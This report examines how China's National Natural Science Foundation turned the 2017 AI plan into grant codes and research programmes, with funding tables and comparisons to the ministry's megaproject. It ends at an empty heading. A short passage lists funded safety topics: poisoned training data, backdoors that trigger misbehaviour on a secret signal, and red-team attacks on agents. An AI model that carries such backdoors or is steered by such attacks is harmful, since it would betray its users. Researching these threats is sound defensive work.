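# The National Natural Science Foundation of China and the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

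## What the 2017 plan asked of basic research and of the foundation

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the Chinese state's main funder of basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a product. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan covers topics from the theory of machine learning to smart farms and courtrooms. In its one clause about NSFC, the State Council called for more support for cross-disciplinary AI research and for AI topics that scientists choose themselves. The plan's central research effort was a separate AI megaproject under the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST).

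NSFC dates from 1986 and gives out most of its money through a yearly competition. Researchers at universities and institutes submit proposals, other specialists in the field judge them, and the foundation funds those rated highest. The National Natural Science Foundation of China's *关于2019年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* (2018), the notice for the 2019 round, set an application period of 1 to 20 March for most categories. The categories range from grants for young scientists to large centres and research instruments. In the largest category, the General Programme, applicants choose their own topics, which Chinese policy documents call "free exploration".

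In 2017 the foundation received 202,317 applications and awarded about 29.9 billion yuan, according to its *2019年度国家自然科学基金申请布置会*, a briefing on the 2019 round. Of this, 25.57 billion yuan was for the direct costs of research, including some money from joint-funding partners, and an estimated 4.3 billion was for indirect costs such as overheads. In the General Programme, 22.59% of applications succeeded, with an average grant of 589,200 yuan in direct costs. That makes roughly 18,100 grants and two-fifths of all the direct funding. The foundation's *2019年科学基金项目资助概况及下一步改革与资助工作思路* (2019), a set of slides from its planning bureau, gives a lower figure for 2017 of about 26.7 billion yuan, which is the year's project budget rather than the value of the grants awarded.

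### The plan's diagnosis and its goals

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan) is dated 8 July 2017 and was released on 20 July. Li Meng, a vice-minister at MOST, described its history at a briefing the next day (transcript in State Council Information Office, 2017). In July 2016, Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies proposed a major national AI project, and the leadership quickly agreed. MOST, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planners) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan with unnamed "relevant units". Li did not mention NSFC, which may or may not have been among them. In The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018), Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese defence technology, argued that the decision was partly influenced by the victory of Google DeepMind's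 program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

The plan opens with a mixed assessment of China's AI research. The State Council ranked China second in the world in AI papers and in patents granted, and claimed a world lead in speech and visual recognition. It also conceded that China lacked "major original results", lagged well behind developed countries in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far less top AI talent than it needed. The plan later lists a weak base in original theory among the main problems to solve.

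DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the best-known English version, merges two of these statements into one, saying that China lacks major original results *in* basic theory, algorithms, chips and other areas. In the Chinese, the lack of original results is a general complaint, and the gap in basic theory is a separate one. The difference matters little, because Li's own summary at the briefing, that original results in basic theory and the other listed areas were still "relatively few", was close to DigiChina's reading. The complaint in both versions is about originality. A later rise in the number of Chinese AI papers would not answer it, since the State Council already counted the volume of papers as a strength.

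The goals come in three steps:

- By 2020, China's AI technology and applications as a whole were to keep pace with the most advanced in the world, with "important progress" in basic theory.
- By 2025, there were to be "major breakthroughs" in basic theory, and some technologies and applications were to lead the world.
- By 2030, theory, technology and applications were all to reach a world-leading level overall, with major breakthroughs in areas such as brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence.

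The 2030 step also contains the plan's most quoted phrase, which DigiChina translates as "the world's primary AI innovation center". Chinese has no articles, so "a main centre" would be an equally faithful translation, and it would describe a more modest ambition.

The same list sets numerical goals for industry, with the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. The goals for theory have no numerical targets, and the State Council did not say how to distinguish "important progress" from a "major breakthrough".

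### The research tasks

The State Council named eight areas of basic theory to develop. Five had clear applications and were expected to improve existing AI technology. The other three were longer-term, more speculative research that might change the field's basic approach.

| Theory | Work called for | Hoped-for result |
|---|---|---|
| **With clear applications** | | |
| Big data intelligence | Learning from data without human labels; deeper reasoning; models built around understanding language | Systems that get from raw data to knowledge, and from knowledge to decisions |
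| Cross-media perception | Cheap, low-energy sensing; active vision in complex scenes; hearing and speech in natural surroundings | Perception beyond human ability |
| Hybrid enhanced intelligence | People and machines learning and deciding together; intuitive reasoning; models of cause and effect | Joint systems that learn and think at or above human level |
| Swarm intelligence | How large groups organise and learn, and which incentives make them productive | A theory of collective intelligence over the internet |
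| Autonomous coordination and decision-making | Shared perception, control and planning among unmanned systems | A theoretical framework for autonomous machines |
| **Longer-range** | | |
| Advanced machine learning | Learning that adapts and directs itself; learning from few examples; deep reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | AI that people can interpret and that copes with new situations |
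| Brain-inspired computing | How brains encode information, remember, learn and reason | New large-scale computing models based on the brain |
| Quantum intelligent computing | Quantum methods to speed up machine learning; mixtures of quantum and conventional computing | A design for quantum AI systems |

Some of the labels are misleading in English. At the State Council Information Office briefing, Li explained "swarm intelligence" as pooling the intelligence of many people through the internet and big data. Drones, which the English term suggests, belong with driverless vehicles under autonomous coordination. "Cross-media" refers to combining different kinds of input, such as images and sound, and Li pointed out that it has nothing to do with the news media.

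Some of the tasks were much closer to existing research than others. Deep reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo relied on, was already an active field in 2017. The State Council also wanted researchers to look for quantum patterns in human cognition, a more speculative task. The big-data heading includes mathematical models for "general" AI, meaning systems with broad abilities instead of skill at one task, but the plan does not develop the idea.

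The timetable puts the applied theories first. The 2020 goal includes all five of them but none of the three longer-range ones. Brain-inspired intelligence first appears in the goals for 2030, and quantum computing does not appear in any of the goals.

Alongside the eight theories, the State Council asked for cross-disciplinary exploratory research. It wanted AI researchers to work with neuroscientists, psychologists, mathematicians, economists and sociologists, among others, and it singled out the mathematics behind AI algorithms and the theory of AI law and ethics. It also encouraged scientists to explore freely and promised support for highly original, "non-consensus" work, meaning ideas on which experts disagree. Peer review is poorly suited to choosing such work, because a panel that ranks proposals by the average opinion of specialists will tend to mark down ideas that divide them.

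### "1+N" and the clause on NSFC

The plan divides the work through a funding scheme called "1+N". The "1" is the new AI megaproject, which pays for tasks specified in advance. The "N" is the AI work in all the state's other research programmes. The State Council described the megaproject as the core and the existing programmes as its support.

The plan lists the five applied theories as the megaproject's theory tasks. The list ends with the Chinese for "and so on", so it does not exclude the other three. However, under "N", the plan assigns two of them, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing, to other megaprojects in the same Science and Technology Innovation 2030 programme. Advanced machine learning, arguably the theory most central to modern AI, is not named in either half of the scheme.

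The plan mentions NSFC in the second half of a sentence in the "N" paragraph. The first half is about the National Key R&D Programme, another large state research programme, which was to keep funding high-performance computing and do more for AI. In the second half, which is 33 characters long, the State Council directed the National Natural Science Fund to strengthen its support for cross-disciplinary research and free exploration in frontier areas of AI.

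The clause names the fund rather than the foundation that runs it, which is consistent with the rest of the paragraph, a list of programmes rather than agencies. The verb "strengthen" is more important, because it means doing more of something already under way, and NSFC already supported free exploration as part of its ordinary work. The State Council was asking the foundation to direct more of that work towards AI. The wording did not require a new kind of grant.

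The cross-disciplinary work and free exploration that NSFC was to support also appear in the earlier passage on exploratory research, which uses the same Chinese term for free exploration. We can reasonably infer that the drafters saw the research in that passage as naturally NSFC's work, although the plan never explicitly assigns it to NSFC or limits NSFC to it. The phrase "frontier areas of AI" is broad enough to include all eight theories.

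The full Chinese text does not name NSFC or its fund anywhere else. The word for "fund" appears several more times, mostly in passages about government investment funds, venture capital and a proposed market-run AI fund. The one exception is in the title of an inter-ministerial conference that manages state science programmes ("special projects, funds and so on"). The State Council told MOST to use this conference to run the megaproject and coordinate it with other programmes. The ministry could therefore coordinate with NSFC's work through the conference, but the foundation is given no task of its own there.

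The clause sets no budget, target or deadline for NSFC, and does not specify how many projects the foundation should fund or on what topics. The "N" paragraph gives no figures for the other programmes either, and the megaproject also appears without a sum. This vagueness makes the foundation's later performance hard to judge, because almost any increase in its AI grants would satisfy the request. An increase could also have happened without the plan, simply because more researchers were applying to work on AI.

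The State Council said that the main point of the "N" projects was to link up with the megaproject. But when applicants choose their own topics, a funder such as the foundation has limited means of making those topics fit someone else's list of tasks.

MOST's officials did not mention NSFC when they presented the plan. At the State Council Information Office briefing, Qin Yong, who headed the ministry's high-technology department, gave big data, cloud computing, robots, quantum technology and brain science as examples of the "N". On the same day, in *科技部副部长解读我国首个人工智能发展规划*, an interview for the state news agency Xinhua, Chen, Yu and Hu asked Wang Zhigang, the ministry's party secretary, what the ministry would do next. Wang said it would launch the megaproject, run local trials, promote open-source platforms, and carry out policy research and publicity. The omission is only weak evidence that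 NSFC's part was minor, because these officials were mainly describing their own ministry's work.

### The bodies that were to carry out the plan

The State Council put an existing leading group on science and technology reform in charge of overall coordination. It also ordered the creation of an office inside MOST to push the plan forward day to day and a committee of experts to advise on strategy. Murphy, in *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, dates both new bodies to a kick-off meeting that MOST held on 15 November 2017.

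It is unclear whether NSFC had a seat in the office. The plan states only that the office is in MOST. Murphy and USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan* both count 15 members. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) gives a different number, MOST plus 15 other agencies, and a different founding date, September 2017. Murphy's version is probably safer because it draws on Xinhua and MOST's own website. None of these accounts gives the full membership. Kania, in The Diplomat, names six members: MOST, the economic planners, the industry ministry and three bodies concerned with military technology. NSFC is not among the six, but it could hold one of the seats not named.

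The 27-member advisory committee, led by the computer scientist Pan Yunhe, did include a senior NSFC figure. Gao Wen, a specialist in visual processing at Peking University, is also listed by New America as a deputy director of NSFC. Murphy groups him with the academicians, who made up most of the committee, so this was more a personal link than an institutional one. It is also unclear how much the committee had to do with basic research. One member, Min Wanli of the technology company Alibaba, told a Chinese newspaper that its job was to give the government professional guidance on AI, particularly on developing the industry. When Murphy was writing, Chinese media had reported only two events that the whole committee attended, the kick-off and a meeting in February 2019.

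The State Council also promised to divide the plan into tasks, each with a responsible body and a schedule, and to review progress every year and at the midpoint. Any specific AI target that NSFC received under the plan would have been in the follow-up documents.

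## How the foundation turned the request into grants and programmes

Within five months of the plan's release, NSFC held an expert meeting on what AI research to fund and gave AI its own code in the open competition. From 2020 it added programmes in which it set the topics itself. Of the documents behind these steps, only a paper from the expert meeting names the 2017 plan. The others are linked to it only by timing and similar wording. By contrast, MOST's call for megaproject proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* (2020), states in its opening line that its purpose is to carry out the plan.

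### The expert forum of December 2017

NSFC uses its Shuangqing Forums, meetings of invited experts, to choose future funding directions. The 194th took place in Changsha on 2 and 3 December 2017. Its two themes were basic research in AI and the use of AI to upgrade manufacturing. According to NSFC's *The 194th Shuangqing Forum Turns Spotlight on Basic Theory and Applications* (2017), 54 experts from 34 universities, institutes and companies attended, along with more than 20 young scholars.

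*人工智能的回顾与展望* (Wu, Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2018) reported the results in NSFC's journal and presented the decision to carry out the 2017 plan as the background to the forum. This link is documented but loose. There were also personal links, since the paper's 16 authors included Pan Yunhe, who led the plan's advisory committee, and Gao Wen, a member of that committee and a deputy director of NSFC. Three other authors worked in NSFC's information sciences department.

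The authors were impressed by deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, but they criticised its models as "black boxes" that relied too much on labelled data and made little use of logic or existing knowledge. They also thought the models adapted poorly to new conditions and were easy to attack. Many of these criticisms reappear in NSFC's later calls.

For the following five years, the authors proposed 19 funding directions, which fall into six groups:

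| Group | Directions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The brain and brain-inspired computing | 7 | How brain regions interact; low-power chips modelled on neurons; mathematical models of memory |
| Process manufacturing | 4 | Sensing conditions inside a plant; turning operators' knowledge into software; automatic control |
| Language, vision and reasoning | 3 | Understanding whole documents; interpreting complex scenes; reasoning across text, sound and images |
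| Theory of machine learning | 2 | Methods based on probability; learning in open, changing environments |
| Quantum machine learning | 1 | Quantum algorithms that speed up learning |
| Other | 2 | Tests for conversational systems; online education |

This is quite different from the plan's order of priorities. Ten of the 19 directions correspond to the plan's three longer-range theories, and seven of those ten to brain-inspired computing, which comes late in the plan's timetable. Swarm intelligence, one of the five applied theories, has no direction of its own. Human-machine teamwork and autonomous coordination appear mainly in the manufacturing proposals. The authors clearly knew the plan's categories, because they described the current state of AI through five trends that match the applied theories, but they did not use those categories to organise their recommendations.

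Process manufacturing, which covers industries such as steel, chemicals and building materials, is not one of the eight theories. The case for it was partly scientific. These plants run on physical and chemical reactions that are hard to describe mathematically, and their many stages affect one another, so experienced staff still make many of the decisions. Automating these decisions means learning from small, incomplete data sets and balancing conflicting goals. The forum's guest list probably mattered too, since four authors came from laboratories that specialise in controlling industrial processes, and two more from Central South University, which supported the forum.

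### A separate code for AI

Applicants to NSFC label each proposal with a code for its field. NSFC introduced F06, the code for artificial intelligence, in its guide to the 2018 competition, *2018年度国家自然科学基金项目指南* (2018). Its briefing slides, *2018年项目申请注意事项*, show that it formed F06 from parts of the codes for computer science (F02) and automation (F03).

The foundation was already funding AI. In 2017, NSFC awarded 166 General Programme grants under the heading "artificial intelligence and intelligent systems", which belonged to the division for automation. The new code came under the same division.

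The main code on an NSFC application determines which department receives it and which experts review it, while an optional second code gives supplementary information. Before 2018, someone proposing work on machine learning had to present it as computer science or automation, and risked getting reviewers who were mainly interested in other parts of those fields. With F06, the foundation could draw on AI specialists and compare AI proposals with one another. The guide does not mention a separate budget for the code.

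NSFC said it created F06 to promote basic research in AI, develop its theory and key technologies, and train researchers. It did not mention the 2017 plan in this explanation, but it encouraged AI researchers to work with other natural scientists and with scholars in the humanities and social sciences, which fits the State Council's request for cross-disciplinary work. The timing fits too, since the guide's preface is dated 15 December 2017, less than two weeks after the Changsha forum. NSFC had therefore very likely decided on the code before the experts met.

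The scope was broad from the start. NSFC listed seven areas:

- the foundations of AI
- machine learning
- machine perception and pattern recognition
- natural language processing
- knowledge representation
- intelligent systems
- AI inspired by cognitive science and neuroscience

F06 began with a single second-level code divided into 38 smaller topics. NSFC had reorganised F06 by May 2020, when applicants to a call for proposals had to choose between two second-level codes, F0601 and F0602.

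Ordinary grants under F06 most closely match the "free exploration" in the State Council's request, since applicants pick the topic. The sums are modest. In 2017 the average General Programme grant in the information sciences was 595,600 yuan in direct costs, normally spread over four years.

The foundation created F07 at the same time as F06, for work that combines information science with other fields. It began with two branches: educational technology, and problems shared with mathematics, including the mathematics of AI. The second branch matches one of the plan's requests, but the foundation did not cite the plan here either.

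### The 2020 call for original research

NSFC moved closer to setting the topic itself with *2020年度国家自然科学基金指南引导类原创探索* (2020), a call for original research on AI theory for "complex objects", meaning systems whose parts interact on several scales at once. Its examples include a large project on the Earth's deep geological past and the clean use of coal and oil.

The call addresses one weakness of deep learning, that people cannot explain how its models reach their results. NSFC wanted researchers to build known physical laws and logical relations into AI systems, so that less of a model's behaviour would come from unexplained patterns in data. It divided the work into three directions:

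- **Data:** building data sets that include prior scientific knowledge, such as the physical relations between measurements.
- **Models:** designing learning systems that represent how processes on different scales affect one another.
- **Behaviour:** analysing when a complex system is stable and when it changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes.

NSFC planned to fund at most ten projects, each for one to three years and generally with no more than 1 million yuan a year, so the whole call would have cost about 30 million yuan at most. Applicants needed some experience of basic research but no senior academic title. They first submitted an outline of up to 2,000 characters on the idea's originality, scientific merit and potential impact, and only those who passed this stage wrote a full proposal. This process could help the unconventional work that the State Council wanted to support,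 but that would depend on how reviewers treated risky ideas.

The foundation justified the call by citing the leadership's general instructions to strengthen basic research, without naming the 2017 plan. The call's link to the Changsha forum is clearer, because the contact for scientific questions, Wu Guozheng, was one of the three NSFC officials who co-wrote the forum paper.

### The Major Research Plan on explainable and generalizable AI

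The foundation's largest known programme devoted to AI methods is a Major Research Plan, a type of programme that funds many projects over several years around a few set questions. Its earliest known guide is NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022). NSFC took applications in June 2022 for projects starting in January 2023.

NSFC based the programme on much the same criticisms of deep learning as the forum paper: models are hard to explain, easily misled, hungry for data and computing power, and weakly supported by theory. It set three scientific questions, which have stayed the same in every guide since:

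1. **How does deep learning work?** Researchers are to explain how a model depends on the settings chosen before training. They are also to develop theories of what functions a network can represent, how large its errors on unseen data will be, and whether its training settles on a solution.
2. **How can AI become explainable and generalizable?** The proposed route is to combine learning from data with explicit rules. The resulting methods should be accurate and should not need large amounts of labelled data.
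3. **How can the new methods serve science?** This includes new physical models, open scientific databases and demonstrations on hard scientific problems.

Applicants have less freedom here than under F06. They write their own titles, aims and methods, but each proposal must fit one of the directions in that year's guide and contribute to the three questions. Applicants must also hold a senior academic title, which excludes most early-career researchers. Grant winners must share data and attend a yearly meeting.

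#### From theory to large models and applications

The questions stayed the same, but the research directions changed almost every year. NSFC's *关于发布可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2023年度项目指南的通告* (2023) listed 18 of them. Many were mathematical, such as the theory of neural networks and the use of machine learning to solve differential equations. Others were in biology and chemistry. One direction required researchers to design at least three new medical proteins with AI and to halve the time that traditional experiments take. Language models appeared only as tools within other topics.

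NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南* (2024) changed that by adding a research direction on the basic problems of large models, including why performance improves predictably with size and why step-by-step reasoning helps a model. It also called for models that combine at least three kinds of data and have at least 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. An open category let applicants propose any new algorithm or model related to the programme, which restored a little free exploration.

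NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) introduced larger "integration" projects. One was to design a general-purpose model that separates memory from reasoning, and to train it from scratch on at least a trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

Most of the 11 directions in NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026) are applications in science, medicine and engineering. They include AI that reads tissue samples and the design of stellarators, a type of fusion reactor. One of the four integration projects is still theoretical, covering how neural networks learn and how to design better ones. But another requires at least three working prototypes of aircraft or space engines, which is far from basic research as NSFC usually defines it.

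#### The money

The planned grants changed along with the topics. The amounts below are for direct costs.

| Guide | Exploratory projects | Key projects | Integration projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25, about 800,000 yuan each, 3 years | 6–8, about 3 million yuan each, 4 years | None |
| 2023 | 25–30, about 800,000 yuan each, 3 years | 6–8, about 3 million yuan each, 4 years | None |
| 2024 | About 25, up to 800,000 yuan each, 3 years | About 6, about 3 million yuan each, 4 years | None |
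| 2025 | About 15, about 400,000 yuan each, 3 years | About 6, about 3 million yuan each, 4 years | About 3, 8–12 million yuan each, 4 years |
| 2026 | None | About 5, about 2 million yuan each, 3 years | About 4, 3–5 million yuan each, 3 years |

None of these guides gives a total budget. The planned grants add up to roughly 180 to 220 million yuan over the five years, but the amounts awarded may differ.

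The end of exploratory grants suggests that the programme is nearing its final stage, in which the foundation builds on earlier results instead of looking for new ideas, though NSFC has not given an end date. The 2026 grants also look small for the work required. The team working on tissue samples is to use 3 to 5 million yuan to collect data from 500,000 patients, train a model with at least 30 billion parameters and test the results in at least 100 medical institutions. It would presumably need substantial money or computing power from elsewhere.

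#### How close is it to the 2017 plan?

The programme's title closely resembles a goal in the 2017 plan, in which the State Council called for advanced machine learning to produce AI that is highly interpretable and generalizes well. NSFC's programme fills some of the gap that the "1+N" scheme left in this area of theory.

The two goals are not identical, however. In the plan, "generalizes" is a technical term for performing well on data that a model has not seen before. NSFC's word, *ke tongyong*, is closer to "usable for general purposes", and the foundation explained it in 2022 as a common set of methods for different fields and kinds of data. According to a translator's note in an English version of NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023), *tongyong* also appears in the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence. The guides do not set general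 intelligence as a goal.

The official justification is broader than the plan. In every guide, NSFC refers to the country's "major strategic needs" in AI and to China's position in international scientific competition, but it does not name the 2017 plan. The programme's title also uses "next-generation" (*xiayidai*), where the State Council wrote "new generation" (*xinyidai*). The programme's similarity to the plan could reflect the plan's influence or the state of the field, since researchers in many countries were worried about unexplainable models by 2022.

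#### Safety topics and a neighbouring programme

The programme has also funded some work on AI safety, mostly on privacy and on protecting models from attack. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. In 2022, NSFC offered exploratory grants for "safe and reliable" AI. The topics included inputs designed to fool a model, poisoned training data, and "backdoors" that make a model misbehave on a secret signal. A separate key project was to protect personal data while reducing a model's accuracy by no more than 1%. The 2023 direction focused on privacy, and in 2024 NSFC added ways to assess whether large models are fair and reliable.

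The 2025 and 2026 guides have no separate safety direction, but some related work remains within other projects. For example, NSFC included risk limits and safe decision-making in a 2026 project on world models, which are AI systems that simulate how an environment will change.

Another Major Research Plan covers software that connects people, computers and physical machines. Its topics include mathematically proving that software combining neural networks with logical rules behaves as intended, according to NYU Shanghai's summary of the 2026 calls, *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026). For 2026, the foundation planned about 25 exploratory and 12 key grants worth nearly 49 million yuan in total, more than it planned for the explainable AI programme that year.

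### The 2024 special programme

NSFC's most direct support for AI safety came through a smaller, faster programme. In NSFC's *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024), the information sciences department invited proposals on the frontiers of data science and AI between 1 and 10 December 2024. The department planned to fund 10 to 15 projects, averaging 2 to 3 million yuan each and totalling 35 million. The projects would run for only two years, until the end of 2026.

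The foundation asked for efficient, low-carbon methods as an alternative to what it called blind competition over computing power. Applicants had to explain how they would test their work on Chinese hardware and software and release their models as open source. The call refers to the needs of "new generation AI development", a phrase from the title of the 2017 plan. This is the closest match in wording among NSFC's calls, but like the others, it does not name the plan.

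NSFC set 12 research directions in three strands, and each applicant had to choose one. Four were about data, including how to create useful training data where real data are scarce and how to reduce false statements by large models. Five were about generative AI, which produces text, images or video. One of these was about shrinking large models to run on small devices, and another was about helping models recognise and influence people's emotions, with tests in psychological counselling.

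The remaining three directions formed a strand on governance and safety:

- **Evaluating AI agents:** Researchers were to identify and measure security and privacy risks when agents based on large models perceive, plan and work together. This included developing attacks to find weaknesses.
- **Making models safer from the inside:** This direction covered why models are vulnerable, how to examine the work of individual artificial neurons, and how to detect and correct abnormal behaviour. It also included watermarks and other ways to protect the copyright of models.
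- **Identifying AI content and aligning models with values:** Researchers were to find reliable ways to recognise AI-generated material. They were also to study alignment (making models act in line with human values), red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and tests for unfair treatment.

This strand goes further than the safety topics in the Major Research Plan, where "alignment" usually means matching different kinds of data, such as images and text. It also covers quite different problems, so a project on copyright watermarks would count towards it as much as one on dangerous behaviour. The call does not specifically mention models that deceive people or resist human control, although the work on abnormal behaviour could include them.

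The foundation did not reserve a share of the money for safety. If it had divided the 35 million yuan evenly among the 12 directions, the three on governance and safety would have received just under 9 million.

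## How the foundation's work fitted with the ministry's AI megaproject

NSFC and MOST have funded much of the same AI research, including basic theory, but usually by different methods. NSFC mostly lets researchers propose their own questions, while MOST sets the megaproject's tasks and teams compete to carry them out. The two bodies have had formal ties since 2018, when MOST took over management of NSFC, and they launched a joint AI initiative in 2023. There is much less evidence that they coordinated their AI grants in practice.

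### How the megaproject works

For each round, MOST publishes a guide that divides the work into numbered tasks. Teams normally bid for a whole task, so a project has to cover all of the task's research and meet every target.

MOST explained the selection process in *科技部关于发布科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南的通知* (2021), its notice for the 2021 round. Teams first submitted an outline of about 3,000 characters, with the backing of a ministry, a provincial science department or an approved industry body. Reviewers chose three to four times as many outlines as there were projects to fund. Those teams then wrote full proposals and defended them by video. If a task attracted no more teams than MOST planned to fund, MOST would halt the competition and reconsider the task for a later guide.

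Most tasks in that round allowed one project, which could involve up to ten institutions and last three to five years. MOST could fund a second team if the top two had similar scores and clearly different technical approaches. It would then assess both partway through and decide how to continue.

The targets became more specific. In the first guide, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, MOST gave each task a general aim and left applicants to propose measurable targets. From 2020 it wrote most of the targets itself. Software for marking school exams, for example, had to recognise handwriting and formulas with at least 96% accuracy. In *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022), MOST added a common test for teams building foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. These projects lasted one year, and continued funding depended heavily on the test results.

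The table shows the four known rounds, including the one in *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南*, the guide that accompanied the 2021 notice.

| Round | Planned state funding (million yuan) | Tasks | Basic theory tasks | Matching funds required per yuan of state money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 | 16 | 7 | 1 yuan for key technologies; 2 for sensors and chips |
| 2020 | 560 | 22 | 5 | 2 yuan for key technologies and applications; 1 for sensors and chips |
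| 2021 | 534 | 21 | 3 | 2 yuan for most other work; 4 for two farming tasks |
| 2022 | 472 | 16 | 2 | 2 yuan for most other work; none for AI law or major scientific problems |

The planned funding totals about 2.44 billion yuan, though MOST may have awarded a different amount. The list may be incomplete, since it has no round for 2019 or any year after 2022. MOST marked the 2022 guide as visible only to registered users of the state's research management system, so it could have run other rounds with little publicity.

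Megaproject grants are far larger than ordinary NSFC grants. In 2018 the megaproject could fund at most 39 projects, at an average of about 22 million yuan each. That is nearly forty times the average General Programme grant in the information sciences in 2017, although a megaproject team could include many more people and institutions.

### Matching funds

For most applied work, teams had to add money from other sources, and MOST encouraged contributions from local governments and the market. If the required ratio of other money to state money was 2:1, a team that received 10 million yuan from the state had to raise at least another 20 million. The two farming tasks of 2021, an advice service and a system for diagnosing livestock disease, had a ratio of 4:1, so the state would pay at most a fifth of the cost.

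Basic theory projects needed no matching funds in any of the four rounds. Companies have less reason to pay for research without a clear product, and a 2:1 matching rule would have excluded many university groups.

How a task was classified could therefore determine who could apply. In its draft of the 2020 guide, MOST classified research on AI safety and security as basic theory. The task included defences against malicious inputs and mathematical checks on whether a neural network behaves as intended. In the final version, MOST moved it to key technologies, where the 2:1 rule applied. A university team would then have needed a sponsor for work that was still partly theoretical.

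### Basic theory in the megaproject

In 2018, basic theory made up seven of the 16 tasks and up to 21 of the 39 possible projects. The draft guide, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, had allowed only one or two projects for each theory task, and the final guide raised the limit to three. MOST also dropped the draft's seventeenth task, an open-source AI platform and a prototype operating system.

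The number of theory tasks fell after that, but the number of possible theory projects rose to 26 in 2020 before dropping to 12 in 2021 and about ten in 2022. MOST did not publish a full breakdown of the budget by area, so it is unclear how much money went to theory.

MOST also went beyond the five applied theories that the 2017 plan listed for the megaproject. Two of the 2020 theory tasks were about neural networks modelled on the brain, and another, "advanced machine learning theory", included quantum machine learning. By then the megaproject covered at least part of each of the eight theories in the plan, so NSFC had no area of AI theory to itself.

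The two funders' methods also overlapped. For the task on advanced machine learning, MOST let researchers born in 1980 or later choose part of the topic and set their own targets, and allowed up to ten projects. In 2022 it set aside 40 million yuan for up to eight similar projects by young scientists. To encourage work across disciplines, it let two leaders apply together. These arrangements resembled the free exploration and cross-disciplinary research that the State Council had asked NSFC to support. NSFC sometimes set numerical targets, as in its project on designing medical proteins.

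### Two ways to fund research on neural networks

In the first task of its 2020 guide, MOST called for new neural networks inspired by the structure and function of the brain. NSFC's Major Research Plan on explainable and generalizable AI, which began two years later, covered much of the same ground.

| | MOST's 2020 task | NSFC's core questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Problems with existing networks** | They need many labelled examples, adapt poorly, use too much energy and are hard to explain | They need too much data and computing power, are easily misled and are hard to explain |
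| **Research wanted** | Networks with memory and other features of real brain circuits; theory of how complex networks cope with new data | Theory of why deep learning works; new methods that combine learning with explicit rules |
| **Measures of success** | Performance in noisy conditions better by an order of magnitude (about tenfold); a similar cut in the labelled data needed for the same performance; explainable results; open-source code | High accuracy, explainability and less need for labelled data, with no figures attached |

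If an existing network needs 100,000 labelled photographs to recognise animals with a certain accuracy, a team on the MOST task would have to build one that does as well with about 10,000. An NSFC grant holder might instead prove how a network's errors on new photographs depend on the number of training examples. That proof would help answer NSFC's first question even if it never led to a better network, but it would not be enough for MOST, which wanted a working model.

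MOST's targets are less exact than they look, because it named neither the existing network to compare against nor the test to use. A tenfold improvement over a weak network is much easier than one over the best network available. MOST also removed a firmer number from the draft, a minimum of a million artificial neurons. That was probably sensible, since a network's size is a poor guide to whether it solves any of the listed problems.

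### NSFC under the ministry's management

The government reorganisation of 2018 made MOST responsible for managing NSFC. Li Jinghai, then the foundation's director, described the arrangement in *全面深化科学基金改革*, a report to a plenary meeting of NSFC's committee in March 2019. The ministry handles overall management, coordination and evaluation. NSFC operates with "relative independence" and is responsible for its own funding plans, grant categories, peer review and choice of projects.

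Li thought experience had shown that the arrangement helped MOST manage the national innovation system while respecting the fund's independence. The foundation's Communist Party leadership had reported twice to the ministry's Party leadership. Wang Zhigang, who had presented the 2017 plan to the press and was now the minister, had visited NSFC several times. Staff had also set up a mechanism to coordinate their everyday work.

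Li's account is useful evidence of how powers were formally divided, but weaker evidence that the division worked well. Li was describing the foundation's own first year under the ministry, and gave no example of the two bodies coordinating their AI research.

### AI for Science

The clearest joint step on AI came in March 2023, when MOST and NSFC launched "AI for Science" to promote the use of AI in research, according to Xinhua's *China launches project to promote use of AI in sci-tech research* (2023). The initiative was meant to help carry out the 2017 plan, according to the state-run Global Times' *China aims to move ahead in AI race with deployment of scientific* (2023). This is a more direct link to the plan than any in NSFC's own calls for AI proposals.

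The initiative covers basic sciences such as mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy, along with drug discovery, genetics, crop and livestock breeding, and new materials. Its tasks include developing AI models for major scientific problems and building specialised research platforms, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled* (2023).

It is unclear how much money or work each body contributed. Both were already funding this kind of research. In August 2022 MOST had offered up to eight megaproject grants for using AI on major problems in fields such as earth science, chemistry and medicine. Applicants chose the problem, and a scientist from that field had to lead the team. A separate task was to build a shared computing platform that ran on Chinese chips. At NSFC, the use of AI in science had been one of the Major Research Plan's three questions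 since 2022.

NSFC dated that programme's 2023 guide 31 March, four days after Xinhua reported the launch of the AI for Science initiative. The guide could have been part of the initiative, but its scientific questions were the same as the year before. AI for Science may therefore have been partly a shared name for existing programmes.

### The 2023 reform and NSFC's new role

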